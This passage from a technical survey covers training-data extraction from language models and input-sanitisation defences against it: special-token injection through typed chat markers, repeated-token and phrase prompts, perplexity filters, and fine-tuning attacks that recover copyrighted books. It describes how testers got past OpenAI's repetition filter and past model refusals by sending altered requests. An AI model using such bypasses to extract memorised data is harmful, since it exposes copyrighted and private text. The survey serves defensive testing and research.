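A score above 0.95 can mean that a model has recalled a record or that it has written a new text of a very common type. Primary-school arithmetic problems follow a limited number of patterns, so with 939,000 records to search, a new question about a child's height will probably be close to an existing one. Barbero and colleagues chose the 0.95 threshold by hand after reading samples at different scores, a method that guards only against obviously poor matches.

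The missing control is a set of comparable records that the model never trained on. In *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026), a paper on image generation, generated images had an average similarity of 0.850 to the nearest of 1.28 million training images. Real photographs kept out of training scored 0.890, so the generated images were less like the training set than new photographs were. Without that comparison, a reader might have taken 0.850 as a sign of copying.

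Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, developed a control of this kind for exact copies. They gave OLMo 2 32B, a base model, 50 tokens from each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages in its training data. It reproduced the next ten tokens exactly in 7.54% of cases, compared with about 1.84% for passages from entries dated after the training data ended. Roughly a quarter of the apparent copies were therefore due to predictable text. With 50 tokens to complete, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so predictability explains very few exact matches of that length.

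They turned the comparison into a formal test. Every candidate record gets a score, and so do *N* control records that the model has not seen. The test then computes

*p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)*

If 4 out of 999 controls score at least as high as the candidate, *p* is 5/1,000, or 0.5%, and predictability alone is unlikely to explain the candidate's score.

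The same test would suit the template attack. Barbero and colleagues have already scored each fine-tuning record by its highest similarity to any of the million outputs. They would need the same score for unused records from the same sources. If the unused records also often scored above 0.95, the measure would mostly be detecting familiar types of question, but if they rarely did, most high scores would reflect recall of the training data. The cleanest version would need a developer to set aside a random portion of the fine-tuning data before training. Some of the set-aside questions might have near-duplicates in the training set, but this would raise the unused records' scores and make the test stricter.

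Without such a control, a change in the similarity score is also hard to interpret. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) describes an intervention that cut exact copying by Pythia 2.8B from 53.5% to 24.8% of outputs. The share that was similar in meaning but not exact rose from 30.7% to 35.6%. The paper warns that the similarity measure cannot separate leakage from legitimate similarity, so the rise could be paraphrased training text or harmless writing on the same subject.

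The examples are still good evidence that some recall took place, because the verbatim polynomial and the shared superscript error are hard to explain otherwise. The proportion of the million outputs that were recalled in this sense is unknown.

### Open-weight models and closed services

Barbero and colleagues limit their claims to open models, where users can let the model start writing in the middle of the user's turn. When they prompted the chat version of Qwen 2.5 7B this way, it wrote a plausible question about a Python error and a worked solution to a problem with nested square roots. They say only that these outputs resemble possible training samples.

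The attack could work on a commercial service only if the service let the model write the user's side of the conversation. The template's closing piece normally prevents this, but the model might write a user message if the service accepted raw text without adding that piece, or if it failed to stop the model at the end of a reply.

Converting the typed name of a marker into the real marker would be a serious mistake, but it would not be enough to let an attacker extract fine-tuning data. The template would still add its closing piece after the user's text, and the model would answer as the assistant, so the attacker would also have to persuade it to continue the fake user turn. Encoding typed markers as plain text makes this harder. Yang and colleagues found that models often obey imitation markers made of ordinary tokens, but it is unclear whether such markers would also make models output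 fine-tuning data.

Some templates contain no reserved tokens. Barbero and colleagues prompted Open-Reasoner-Zero with the opening of its template, a paragraph of ordinary English that describes a conversation between a user and an assistant and ends by introducing the problem. This paragraph had appeared throughout the model's reinforcement learning, and prompting with it made the model output the questions that had followed it. This kind of extraction therefore does not require a special token, as long as some fixed text appears mainly alongside the data in question.

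### When developers introduce the markers

Some developers introduce chat markers before fine-tuning, as the Japanese company Preferred Networks describes in its *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025). Its earlier model separated the parts of a conversation with ordinary Markdown heading symbols. For PLaMo 2, the company created a dedicated separator token and used it from pre-training onwards, in a varied dataset that included questions and answers. It also labelled data-conversion tasks in that dataset with "input" and "output" roles and kept the same labels in the chat template. The company wanted to give the model some chat ability before fine-tuning and to avoid confusing it when users write in Markdown.

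If markers become associated with the fine-tuning data because they are introduced late, the association should be weaker in PLaMo 2. Its separator should elicit a mixture of fine-tuning conversations and question-and-answer text from pre-training. The gap between the full opening and the end-of-document token alone should then be smaller than the 0.035 that Barbero and colleagues measured on OLMo 2. The role names might also matter, since a separator followed by "input" could elicit the data-conversion tasks from pre-training, while one followed by "user" could elicit conversations.

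A large gap in PLaMo 2 would suggest a different cause. Fine-tuning comes last, so it may change what the model predicts after a marker, regardless of how often that marker appeared in earlier training. Nobody appears to have run this test. PLaMo 2 and OLMo 2 also differ in language and design, so a direct comparison would be hard to interpret. Training two copies of a small model that differ only in the stage at which the markers first appear would be more informative.

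Introducing chat-template tokens earlier in training would not necessarily reduce total leakage. It could make the template's opening less useful for extracting a private fine-tuning set while exposing any pre-training text that carries the same marker. Barbero and colleagues note that the distinction between pre-training and fine-tuning data is also becoming less clear, because developers increasingly put mathematics, reasoning and other specially chosen data into earlier stages of training.

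## Input sanitisation step by step

A typed control marker and a long row of braces both look strange, but they cause problems in different places, and only the typed marker has an exact fix.

### Two kinds of fault

Typed markers are dangerous when the software that prepares the input turns them into real special tokens, because part of the user's message, which should be handled as data, then acts as a control signal. The fault lies entirely in that software, and the operator can fix it by encoding the marker as ordinary characters.

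Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compares special-token attacks on language models to SQL injection. In an SQL injection, a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command, and the database executes part of that text. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, and the same idea works for language models.

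The tokeniser converts 200 closing braces or fifty copies of "poem" correctly, but the model responds badly to the result. There is no conversion error to fix, so the operator can only detect such input and block or change it. A rule that does this will miss some triggers and reject some harmless messages.

### Normalising characters and removing invisible ones

Normalisation has to come first because the later steps compare strings or count characters. Suppose an operator limits runs of identical characters, and an attacker makes every second brace full-width. Without normalisation, the rule detects no run. NFKC converts both kinds of brace to the same character, so the rule detects the run.

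Invisible characters such as the zero-width space still count as characters, so placing one between adjacent braces also breaks up the run. Sarabamoun (2025), in *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models*, recommends applying NFC or NFKC before the tokeniser runs, removing zero-width characters, and accepting whitespace and control characters only if they are on an approved list. Sarabamoun also suggests flagging words that mix scripts, such as a Latin word with one Cyrillic letter.

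Sarabamoun's evidence for the threat comes from more than 2,800 attempts to get past the safety rules of seven open-weight models. Requests disguised with zero-width characters succeeded 54.2% of the time. The experiments measured harmful answers, not leaked training data, and did not test the recommended defences.

Checks must run on exactly the string that the tokeniser will encode. For example, a filter might search for the written name of the end-of-document token before a later step removes zero-width characters. A user could then get past the filter by putting a zero-width character inside the name, and the later step would restore the name. A tokeniser with its own normaliser can cause the same problem if the filter checks only the raw text.

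Normalisation can also damage legitimate messages. NFKC replaces a superscript 4 with an ordinary 4, so 6⁴ becomes 64. A service that handles mathematics is better off with NFC, which preserves superscripts. Persian spelling uses the zero-width non-joiner inside words, and some emoji use a zero-width joiner to combine several symbols, so removing these characters can also cause damage. Sarabamoun therefore asks for separate rules for each script.

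This step does little against leaks by itself, since 200 ordinary closing braces are unchanged after normalisation.

### Encoding typed markers as plain text

To stop typed markers from becoming real ones, the software must convert the user's text to numbers separately from the operator's markers. Mistral AI's *Control Tokens* describes how the company made this change in its own models. Mistral's first tokeniser encoded the markers around a user's message as ordinary strings, together with the message, so a user could type the same strings and break the template. In later versions, each marker exists only as a token number, which nothing a user types can produce. The software inserts the opening number, encodes the message by itself, and inserts the closing number.

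User text has to be sanitised before the template joins the messages, because afterwards a marker typed by a user is identical to one from the template. If the operator switches on plain-text encoding only then, the tokeniser also splits the template's markers, and the model no longer receives the special tokens that mark where each turn begins.

Willison hoped that Hugging Face's chat-template function would handle typed markers correctly, but wanted confirmation. The audit of chat tokenisers by Yang and colleagues suggests that it does not.

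Encoding each message separately can introduce extra spaces, because some tokenisers add a space at the start of every piece of text they encode. Mistral's did this until the company switched tokeniser libraries. An operator who adds separate encoding to an existing model should check that the resulting tokens match the format the developer used in training.

An operator could delete typed markers instead, but deletion is easier to get around. A user can write one marker inside another, so that deleting the inner one joins the halves of the outer one. Deletion also garbles legitimate messages, such as a programmer's question about chat templates, while plain-text encoding keeps every character the user typed.

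In *Token Injection*, a 2025 talk at the Black Hat Europe security conference, Ding and Xu showed that typed markers can also crash the software that serves a model. They sent vLLM, a widely used serving program, a text-only message containing the markers for a video. The program counted the video markers and tried to look up the dimensions of each video. No video was attached, so the lookup failed and the whole engine stopped. Similar messages crashed TensorRT-LLM and Ollama, two other serving programs.

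vLLM's developers fixed the fault, as did Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft, whose cloud services were also affected. The developers of four open-source projects, including Ollama, had not responded, and the developers of a fifth, MLX, did not consider it a vulnerability. Ding and Xu then ran an automated search for a way to read or alter other users' conversations through the same fault, and found none. This is weak evidence that no such way exists, because they had no access to the providers' systems.

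### What widely used libraries do by default

The default treatment of a typed marker varies between libraries, and sometimes between functions of the same program.

Hugging Face's `split_special_tokens` option splits typed markers into ordinary tokens. Willison notes that the option has existed since August 2023, but it is off by default in the May 2026 documentation. If a marker is removed from the tokeniser's list of special tokens, the tokeniser still treats its typed name as one token. Hugging Face explains that the list only controls which tokens the software skips when it converts token IDs back into text.

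Ding and Xu report that about 0% of open models turn on the splitting option and that serving programs fail to start with it on. A likely reason is that these programs encode the template and the message together, so the option would also split the operator's own markers.

OpenAI's tiktoken raises an error when the input contains a special-token marker. This is safe, but a service can then fail whenever someone pastes a document that mentions one. Setting `disallowed_special` to an empty value removes the error and safely encodes typed markers as plain text, as PyTorch's fine-tuning library, torchtune, does. Setting `allowed_special` to "all" also removes the error, but turns every typed marker into the real token.

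SentencePiece, Google's tokeniser library, splits the typed name of a control symbol into ordinary pieces but keeps a user-defined symbol whole. In its example notebook, the same start marker becomes three pieces or a single token, depending on which kind of symbol the developer made it when training the tokeniser.

The program llama.cpp, which runs open-weight models on personal computers, has had different defaults for whether its functions convert typed markers into special tokens. *server : add parse_special option to /tokenize endpoint* (IsaacDynamo, 2025) documents that the server's tokenising function converts them unless the caller turns this off. *BERT tokenizer fixes*, an earlier change, has the same option off by default in an internal function. *Main+: optionally allow special tokens from user in interactive mode* (hanishkvc) added a flag that a person must set before typed markers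 count as real in interactive use.

| Software | Typed marker by default | How to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face Transformers | real token | `split_special_tokens=True` gives plain text |
| tiktoken | error | `disallowed_special=()` gives plain text |
| torchtune | plain text | |
| SentencePiece, control symbol | plain text | defining it as a user-defined symbol gives one token |
| llama.cpp, server's tokenising function | real token | `parse_special` set to false gives plain text |
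| llama.cpp, internal function | plain text | `parse_special` set to true gives the real token |
| llama.cpp, interactive use | plain text | `--interactive-specials` gives the real token |

An operator can check any setup by encoding a marker's name and counting the tokens. In Willison's example, the assistant marker of Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, becomes the single token 32001 by default and six ordinary tokens with splitting switched on. The check should cover the full path of a chat message, including the template, because the serving program can override a safe tokeniser setting.

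### Limits on length and repetition

The remaining steps deal with ordinary text that triggers a bad response. The simplest is a limit on length, which the operator has to set because Hugging Face's tokeniser doesn't truncate input by default. The limit controls costs but hardly affects leaks, because the repeated-word prompt is far shorter than the documents of many thousands of tokens that honest users send.

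A limit on repetition is more targeted. It rejects or shortens any run of the same character or token that exceeds a set length. In the main comparison by Bai and colleagues, 10,360 of the 10,915 prompts (95%) repeated a single character at least ten times. A limit of nine would have caught all of these and missed only the random mixtures.

A limit of nine would be unworkable for a general chat service, however, because programmers draw lines of hyphens or equals signs in their code and indent it with spaces. A looser limit of 210 characters would have let through the prompts behind 555 of the 4,018 ChatGPT outputs that read like training data, or about 14%. Most of these outputs were never confirmed as leaks, so the share among confirmed leaks could be higher or lower.

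A careful operator counts repeated characters after normalisation and repeated tokens after encoding, because either count alone can miss repetition. The text "poem poem poem" contains no run of identical characters, so only the token count will catch it. Byte-pair encoding, however, may merge 200 braces into few enough tokens to pass a limit of 50, and then only the character count will catch them.

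Shortening a run of repeated characters does less harm than rejecting the message. A line of 60 hyphens in a Markdown table works just as well with three. But shortening changes the user's text, which is a problem when the number of characters matters, as in a data file with fixed column widths.

PyTorch's torchtune splits long repetitions into pieces before encoding them, but this does not limit repetition. It adds the tokens from every piece to the same sequence, so the model still receives the whole run.

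### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter rejects text that a language model finds hard to predict. Unlike entropy, perplexity describes how surprising the actual tokens turned out to be. For a message of *N* tokens,

*log PPL = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)*

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 means that the model was as surprised, on average, as if it had faced 50 equally likely choices at every step. The filter needs these probabilities, so it runs after tokenisation, and an operator without access to the main model's probabilities has to score messages with a second model.

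Random tokens have very high perplexity under any model. The probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary add up to 1, so the average probability in a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens is 1/32,000. Because −log *p* rises more for a probability below this average than it falls for one equally far above it, its expected value for a token drawn at random is at least log 32,000. The perplexity of random tokens therefore tends to be at least the size of the vocabulary.

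A long run of one symbol has a very low perplexity. Suppose a message of 200 braces reaches the model as 200 tokens, and the first has a probability of 0.0001, the next nine 0.5 each and the remaining 190, once the pattern is obvious, 0.99 each. The average of −log *p* is about 0.087, which gives a perplexity of about 1.1. Any perplexity ceiling that admits ordinary English will admit this message. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) confirms the effect for malicious text hidden in documents that a search system passes to a model. The text had a higher perplexity than clean documents, but repeating it brought its perplexity below theirs.

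A filter could flag the end of a very long run if its scoring model diverges and starts to predict something other than the next copy, as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did. A run of 100 would still pass, as would a longer run scored by a model that does not diverge.

A minimum perplexity would catch runs more reliably, but it would also reject software licences, standard code and famous quotations, which have low perplexity because the model has seen them often. A maximum has the opposite weakness, because a passage passes more easily the better the model has memorised it.

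Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested perplexity filters on five chat models. The attack added a suffix of 20 nonsensical tokens, found by automated search, that made the models answer harmful requests. The researchers set the filter's perplexity limit at the highest perplexity of any harmful request without a suffix. At most 1% of the attacks got through the filter on any model.

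The filter also rejected an average of 6.3% of the normal instructions in a standard test set. A windowed version, which scores ten tokens at a time and rejects the message if any window exceeds the ceiling, rejected an average of 8.9%, ranging from 2.5% for one model to 16% for another. Jain and colleagues judged that rejecting one legitimate query in ten would be unacceptable for a service, and suggested sending suspicious prompts to other defences instead.

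Windows help when only a small part of a message is nonsense. If 20 random tokens with an average −log *p* of 10.4 follow 980 tokens of normal text averaging 3, the whole message averages only 3.15. A window inside the random part averages about 10.4.

False alarms are likely to be more common for technical messages. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity threshold worked extremely well on unreadable attack strings but poorly on readable ones. The paper warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so one threshold may not suit every subject.

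*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) replaces the average with a search for sudden shifts in entropy along the prompt. For each model, its benchmark has 1,012 harmless prompts and 1,012 attacks, which are harmful requests followed by an optimised suffix. The method suits prompts that start in ordinary language and then change to something else. A message made of braces or random tokens from the start may contain no such shift.

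### Classifiers and rephrasing

A classifier, a model trained to sort messages into acceptable and unacceptable ones, can check the normalised text before it reaches the main model. Its usefulness depends on what it was trained to recognise. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, is trained to detect harmful content, which a row of braces does not contain.

A gibberish classifier, which flags meaningless input, fits the problem better. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses one from LLM Guard, a toolkit that also scans for prompt injections, toxic language and confidential information. The paper ran the classifier on the full prompt, including the system prompt and an example. The attacks were phrases that distort a model's stated confidence, so the results don't show whether the classifier would recognise a run of symbols.

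Running a large classifier on every message takes a lot of compute, so *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* also studies combining its detector with Llama Guard, and counts how many Llama Guard calls the combination needs.

Rephrasing changes the message without checking whether it is an attack. Jain and colleagues had gpt-3.5-turbo paraphrase each prompt in at most 100 tokens before the main model read it. An optimised suffix depends on exact tokens, which a paraphrase is unlikely to keep. The researchers found that paraphrased instructions work well in most settings but can make answers worse, so they recommend rephrasing only the prompts that a detector has flagged.

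Rephrasing the user's message can fail as a defence against leaks because the model that does the rephrasing has to read the trigger first. Given 200 braces, it has no sentence to paraphrase and may itself diverge, and its output then goes to the main model as the user's message. A low cap on the length of the paraphrase limits the damage, but also loses content from any long document that a user sends.

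Jain and colleagues also consider retokenisation, which breaks tokens into smaller ones. It might stop the repeated-word attack, because gpt-3.5-turbo kept repeating the word as instructed when it had two or more tokens. It could backfire with braces, because splitting tokens that each stand for several braces would produce a longer run of identical tokens, and such repetition causes divergence according to the attention-sink account.

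### Six inputs and three rules

The next table applies three rules to six messages. Plain-text encoding treats any typed marker as ordinary characters. The run limit rejects messages with more than 50 identical characters in a row. The perplexity ceiling rejects messages that are much harder for a model to predict than normal English. The outcomes are inferred from how the rules work and from the findings above, not from an experiment.

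| Message | Plain-text encoding | Run limit of 50 | Perplexity ceiling | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 closing braces | no change | rejects | passes | caught |
| Typed name of an end-of-document token | seven ordinary tokens in tiktoken | passes | probably passes | made harmless |
| A JSON file | no change | passes | may reject | possibly wrongly caught |
| A Markdown table with a 60-hyphen rule | no change | rejects | passes | wrongly caught |
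| 20 random tokens | no change | passes | rejects | caught |
| A novel's first sentence with a request to continue | no change | passes | passes | missed |

Each rule catches something the others miss. Plain-text encoding is the only one that raises no false alarm, because it rejects nothing and changes only how the tokeniser reads a marker's name. If the attacker sent the 20 random tokens as text and one happened to be a reserved marker, this encoding would handle that too.

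Raising the run limit to 100 would let the Markdown table through and still stop the 200 braces, but the attacker could then send 100 braces. Fifty copies of a word, fewer than the number of hyphens in the table, were enough to make Pythia 12B diverge. No run limit separates the two cases cleanly, so it is better to shorten long runs than to reject them.

Whether a filter rejects the JSON file depends largely on its contents. Field names and punctuation are regular and easy to predict, but random identifiers, access keys and compressed data are not. A filter that scores the file in windows is more likely to reject it than one that scores it as a whole, because a single long identifier can fill a window.

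The novel's first sentence passes every rule because it contains no markers or runs and, being well known, has a low perplexity. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) found the same weakness with fluent attempts to bypass safety rules, where a perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 records at any of five thresholds. A student could send the same message about the novel for a good reason, so the text alone is not enough to decide whether to block it.

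### What researchers have tested and what they have only proposed

Of these steps, plain-text encoding has the clearest test results, from Yang and colleagues. Jain and colleagues and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* also measured what perplexity filters caught, but the attacks they tested sought harmful answers or used hidden instructions. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether any of these steps reduces confirmed leaks from symbol prompts.

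Bai and colleagues propose defences to their attack but do not test them. For commercial models, they suggest detectors and rephrasing of prompts. For open-weight models, they suggest adding protective instructions or examples of good behaviour to the prompt, safety alignment, and training on attack prompts. They argue such defences can work if the defender knows the patterns of the attack sequences.

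That condition limits the proposal. A detector built to recognise the published patterns can reject the published prompts, but the original paper already combines 56 characters in five ways, and an attacker can invent others. The list for open-weight models also relies on a cooperative user. Anyone who holds the weights can leave protective instructions out of the prompt, so only the two training methods would remain.

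A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could send the 10,915 prompts to an open model with searchable training data, with and without each rule, and count confirmed leaks. They would also need a large sample of real messages containing code, tables and data files to measure how many honest users each rule would block.

### Tools for testing a service

Operators can already send known trigger prompts to their own systems. *Fuzz AI Files* supplies such prompts for ZAP, an open-source program that looks for security flaws in websites. Fuzzing means sending a program many unusual inputs to see whether it fails. Some of the files cover the divergence attack, the Special Characters Attack and repetition prompts meant to make a model loop. Others test whether a model reveals memorised secrets such as credit card numbers. Each file also describes how the system should behave.

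ZAP links at least its simplest file, which asks for training data outright, to Measure 2.7.2 of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST. According to ZAP, the test is whether an organisation has ways to detect the theft of training data, including access controls and alarm thresholds. An operator should therefore check its logs and alerts as well as the model's replies.

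These files can show that a service rejects a prompt or that a model diverges, but they cannot confirm that the resulting text came from the training data. If a company uses someone else's model and cannot search the training set, any divergence is worth investigating, even if the output looks like nonsense.

The *Special Token Injection* plugin for Promptfoo, a tool for testing AI applications, writes messages containing typed markers meant to close the user's turn and open a false system message. It then checks the reply for signs that the model followed the false instruction.

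A Promptfoo test can fail either because the tokeniser produced a real marker or because the model followed an imitation made of ordinary tokens. The operator can tell which by counting the tokens that the marker's name produces in the final input. If there is only one, the operator should correct the encoding, but if there are several, the encoding works and the problem is in how the model responds to the imitation.

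## What input sanitisation does not stop

Input sanitisation changes which messages reach a model but not the model's weights, so the model still holds all the text it has memorised. Each rule blocks one way of extracting that text and leaves others open. OpenAI's handling of the repeated-word attack is the best-documented case, because outside testers kept trying the filter while the company was changing it.

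### OpenAI's filter and what got past it

Around the time the attack became public in November 2023, OpenAI began to reject prompts that repeated a single token many times. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024), written for Dropbox, reports that on 4 January 2024 OpenAI's service refused a message that repeated the word "I". ChatGPT also started to flag requests to repeat a word forever as a breach of its terms, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation*.

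A filter for repeated tokens needs a companion rule to catch prompts such as "Repeat this word forever: poem". That prompt contains "poem" only once, and the repetition occurs in the model's reply, which an input filter does not check.

Dropbox found that the filter for repeated tokens also missed repeated phrases of two tokens, since it covered only single tokens, as the published attack did. On 8 January 2024 the Dropbox team sent GPT-3.5 the string "jq_THREADS" 2,048 times, and the model replied with text from the documentation of jq, a tool for processing JSON files. The next day they sent GPT-4 the phrase "/goto maiden" 12,000 times. It replied with twelve verses of Genesis, close to the 2016 English Standard Version but not identical. Some requests with the same phrase did not produce the passage.

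Both outputs meet the usual standard of 50 matching tokens only with some allowance. The four matching sentences from the jq page share 11, 43, 21 and 37 tokens with the original, so no single run is long enough, but 112 matching tokens in four neighbouring sentences are very unlikely to be a coincidence. OpenAI's confirmation that both findings were extraction of training data is better evidence, because OpenAI knows what it trained on. Both texts are public and widely copied, so the harm was small.

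The findings also complicate the explanation of the attack. Nasr and colleagues had found that gpt-3.5-turbo did not diverge when asked to repeat words of several tokens, and their attack failed on GPT-4. The Dropbox team put thousands of copies of the phrase in the prompt and the earlier team used fifty, which may explain the different results. But the attention-sink proof does not predict that a two-token phrase will resemble the first token of an input, however often it is repeated. Either a weaker version of that effect is enough for the attack to work, or the attack works for another reason.

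Dropbox reported the problem on 24 January, and by 29 January OpenAI's filter was also rejecting repeated phrases. Breitenbach and Wood describe no way past the wider filter. Speed of repair is the best argument for this kind of defence, since a provider can change a rule on its own servers within days, while retraining a large model takes far longer. But someone has to report the gap first, and Dropbox found the jq string by chance during its own security testing.

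A provider can detect repetition without listing every repeated unit, because compression software such as zlib shrinks any long repetition, however many tokens the repeated phrase has. The jq prompt was about 22,500 characters long, and zlib would reduce it to less than a hundredth of that, while English prose usually keeps a third or more of its length. A filter for prompts that compress unusually well would have caught both the single-token and two-token versions. It would also catch a spreadsheet full of zeros, and it would miss the short request to repeat a word forever.

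A short request can also make a model produce a very long reply. In January 2024 the Dropbox team used an eight-token prompt to ask GPT-4 to repeat "poem secret" forever, and the model wrote more than 10,700 tokens before the connection timed out after ten minutes. OpenAI added a time limit on its servers but did not confirm the finding as a bug. A cap on reply length deals with this problem better than any check on the input.

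By 2025 Nasr and colleagues could report that OpenAI had patched their particular attack, but they added that the general problem of divergence remained.

### Stand-ins for blocked inputs

An input that a filter blocks may have substitutes with much the same effect. Zhu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) report in *MetaBreak* that removing special tokens from user messages was less effective than anticipated. They studied jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, rather than leakage of training data, but their finding agrees with what Yang and colleagues found about imitation markers.

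For leakage, possible substitutes for a repeated word include cluster prompts, made of related but different words, and random tokens.

The best argument that filtering still helps is that substitutes for a blocked prompt are rarely as good as the original. The repeated words that Nasr and colleagues tried on gpt-3.5-turbo differed enormously in how much training data they yielded, so an attacker left with poor prompts pays far more for each passage. However, this evidence comes from one model. A provider cannot know which substitutes are poor on its own model without testing them, and a filter that blocks the best published prompts may miss a better unpublished one.

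### Ordinary sentences from famous books

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues used a request that looks ordinary, unlike repeated words or rows of braces. They gave four commercial models the first sentence or two of a novel and asked for an exact continuation. If the reply roughly matched the book, they kept asking the model to continue, without giving it any more of the text.

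Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the plain request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused it, so the team sent randomly altered copies of the instruction until one succeeded. They then measured how much of the book appeared in the output, in order and nearly word for word, counting only passages with at least 100 matching words. That threshold is well over twice the usual minimum, which makes chance matches very unlikely.

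The table shows the best run for each model on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Altered requests needed | Share of the book | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

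The settings differed between models, and the team warns against reading the figures as a ranking of risk. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter. This shows that the procedure failed there, but the model may still contain the rest of the book. GPT-4.1 also sometimes refused a request and later fulfilled an identical one.

Sanitisation could have helped with two of the four models. A check for garbled spelling would probably have flagged many of the altered requests, and a limit on failed attempts per account would have interrupted a run of 5,179 attempts. Neither rule applies to Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 3, where the attack used only plain English and the opening of a well-known novel. The same message passed all three rules in the worked example of six inputs, and here it recovered most of a book for a few dollars.

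The team told the four companies about the procedure in September 2025. When the 90-day waiting period ended on 9 December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

These results are the upper end of what the team found. They mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, was already known to have memorised heavily, and even so most of their attempts on the eleven in-copyright books recovered 10% or less. Extraction of one of those books, *The Duchess War*, failed at the first step on all four models. It also failed at that step for a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training data ended, which the team included to check that the method does not produce matches for text the models had not seen.

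Being in the training data is not enough to make a text extractable either. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes the same kind of long extraction attempt on *Sandman Slim*, a novel known to be in Llama's training data. Prompts of various lengths produced a range of plausible alternatives but no passage close to the book.

Ordinary requests therefore work best on famous text, which probably appears many times in the training data. This is mainly a problem for copyright holders. A private email that appears once on an obscure page is harder to extract, and an attacker would also need to know how it begins. But the tests covered only books, so they do not establish how readily an ordinary prompt reveals personal details.

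Even small percentages can be a lot of text. Grok 3 reproduced 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, which is about 3,700 words.

### Fine-tuning on harmless-looking tasks

A customer can fine-tune a model to complete text again, as Nasr and colleagues did with ChatGPT, and then attack it with ordinary openings of documents. After fine-tuning on other excerpts, gpt-3.5-turbo completed at least 50 tokens exactly for about 4% of book passages that might have been in its training data, and at least 75 tokens for 2.5%. The researchers could not tell how many of the passages OpenAI had used, so the rate among those it did use is probably higher. They judged this attack harder to patch than the repeated-word attack, because a fix would require significant changes to the fine-tuning service.

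In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used prompts that did not include even the opening of the document. They cut novels into excerpts of 300 to 500 words, had GPT-4o summarise the plot of each, and fine-tuned three models to expand the summaries into the full text. They then gave the models summaries of books left out of the fine-tuning data. Developers might well train a writing assistant on such a task, and a summary of a scene contains nothing for an input filter to reject.

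Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o wrote scenes that followed the plot in its own words and shared at most 26 consecutive words with any of the 81 books. After fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone, models reproduced passages by other writers, in runs of more than 460 consecutive words. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well on the book used for comparison, and a provider screening that data for anything suspicious would have found only classic fiction.

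Comparing each request with a list of protected passages would not help much either. Of the passages longer than 20 words that GPT-4o reproduced, 39.9% came from a part of the book other than the one summarised in the prompt. A single excerpt from *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different summaries.

The paper's main claim is that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that the method behind this figure is invalid. Cooper, who also worked on the repeated-word study and the book extraction described above, accepts that fine-tuning can bring out memorised text and that the long runs are real, but objects to how the percentage counts short ones.

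The team generated 100 outputs for each excerpt, and the measure marks a word of the book as covered if it belongs to any run of five or more words that appears in at least one output. A five-word match can occur by chance or come from the summary. If a summary says that Frodo and his companion Sam decided one night to go down to the marsh, a fluent model might write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having memorised the book. The team removed matches that repeated five consecutive words of the prompt, but that would not remove this one.

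Two results support Cooper's doubts. For 24 of the 243 book-model pairs, coverage was 20% to 51% although no output contained a run of more than 20 words from its own excerpt. When the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on computer-written children's stories, coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* rose from 6.3% to 19.4%, while the longest copied run stayed at 18 words.

The revised text of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* breaks down the covered words by length of run. For models trained on Murakami and tested on books by other authors, average coverage was 48.5%. Of the covered words, 76.6% were in runs of five to nine words and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 words or more. Multiplying 48.5% by 5.6% gives a rough estimate that 2.7% of a typical book appeared in long runs. Liu and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how closely a summary resembled its excerpt and the length of the longest run that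 a model copied. This suggests that the long runs did not come from the summaries, but it does not test whether the short ones did.

A few books are far above the average:

| Book | Model | Covered by runs of five words or more | Covered by runs of 50 words or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | GPT-4o | 91.9% | 68.9% |
| *The Hunger Games* | GPT-4o | 79.2% | 43.6% |
| *Twilight* | GPT-4o | 85.9% | 43.6% |
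| *Sapiens* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1% | 41.6% |

On the stricter count, the fine-tuned models reproduced about two thirds of one book and over 40% of three others. Those are very large amounts for a request that contains only a plot summary, but they are well below 85–90%, and they are the most extreme cases. The procedure still needs to be tested on books published after the models' training ended, a control like the one Cooper and colleagues developed for exact copies.

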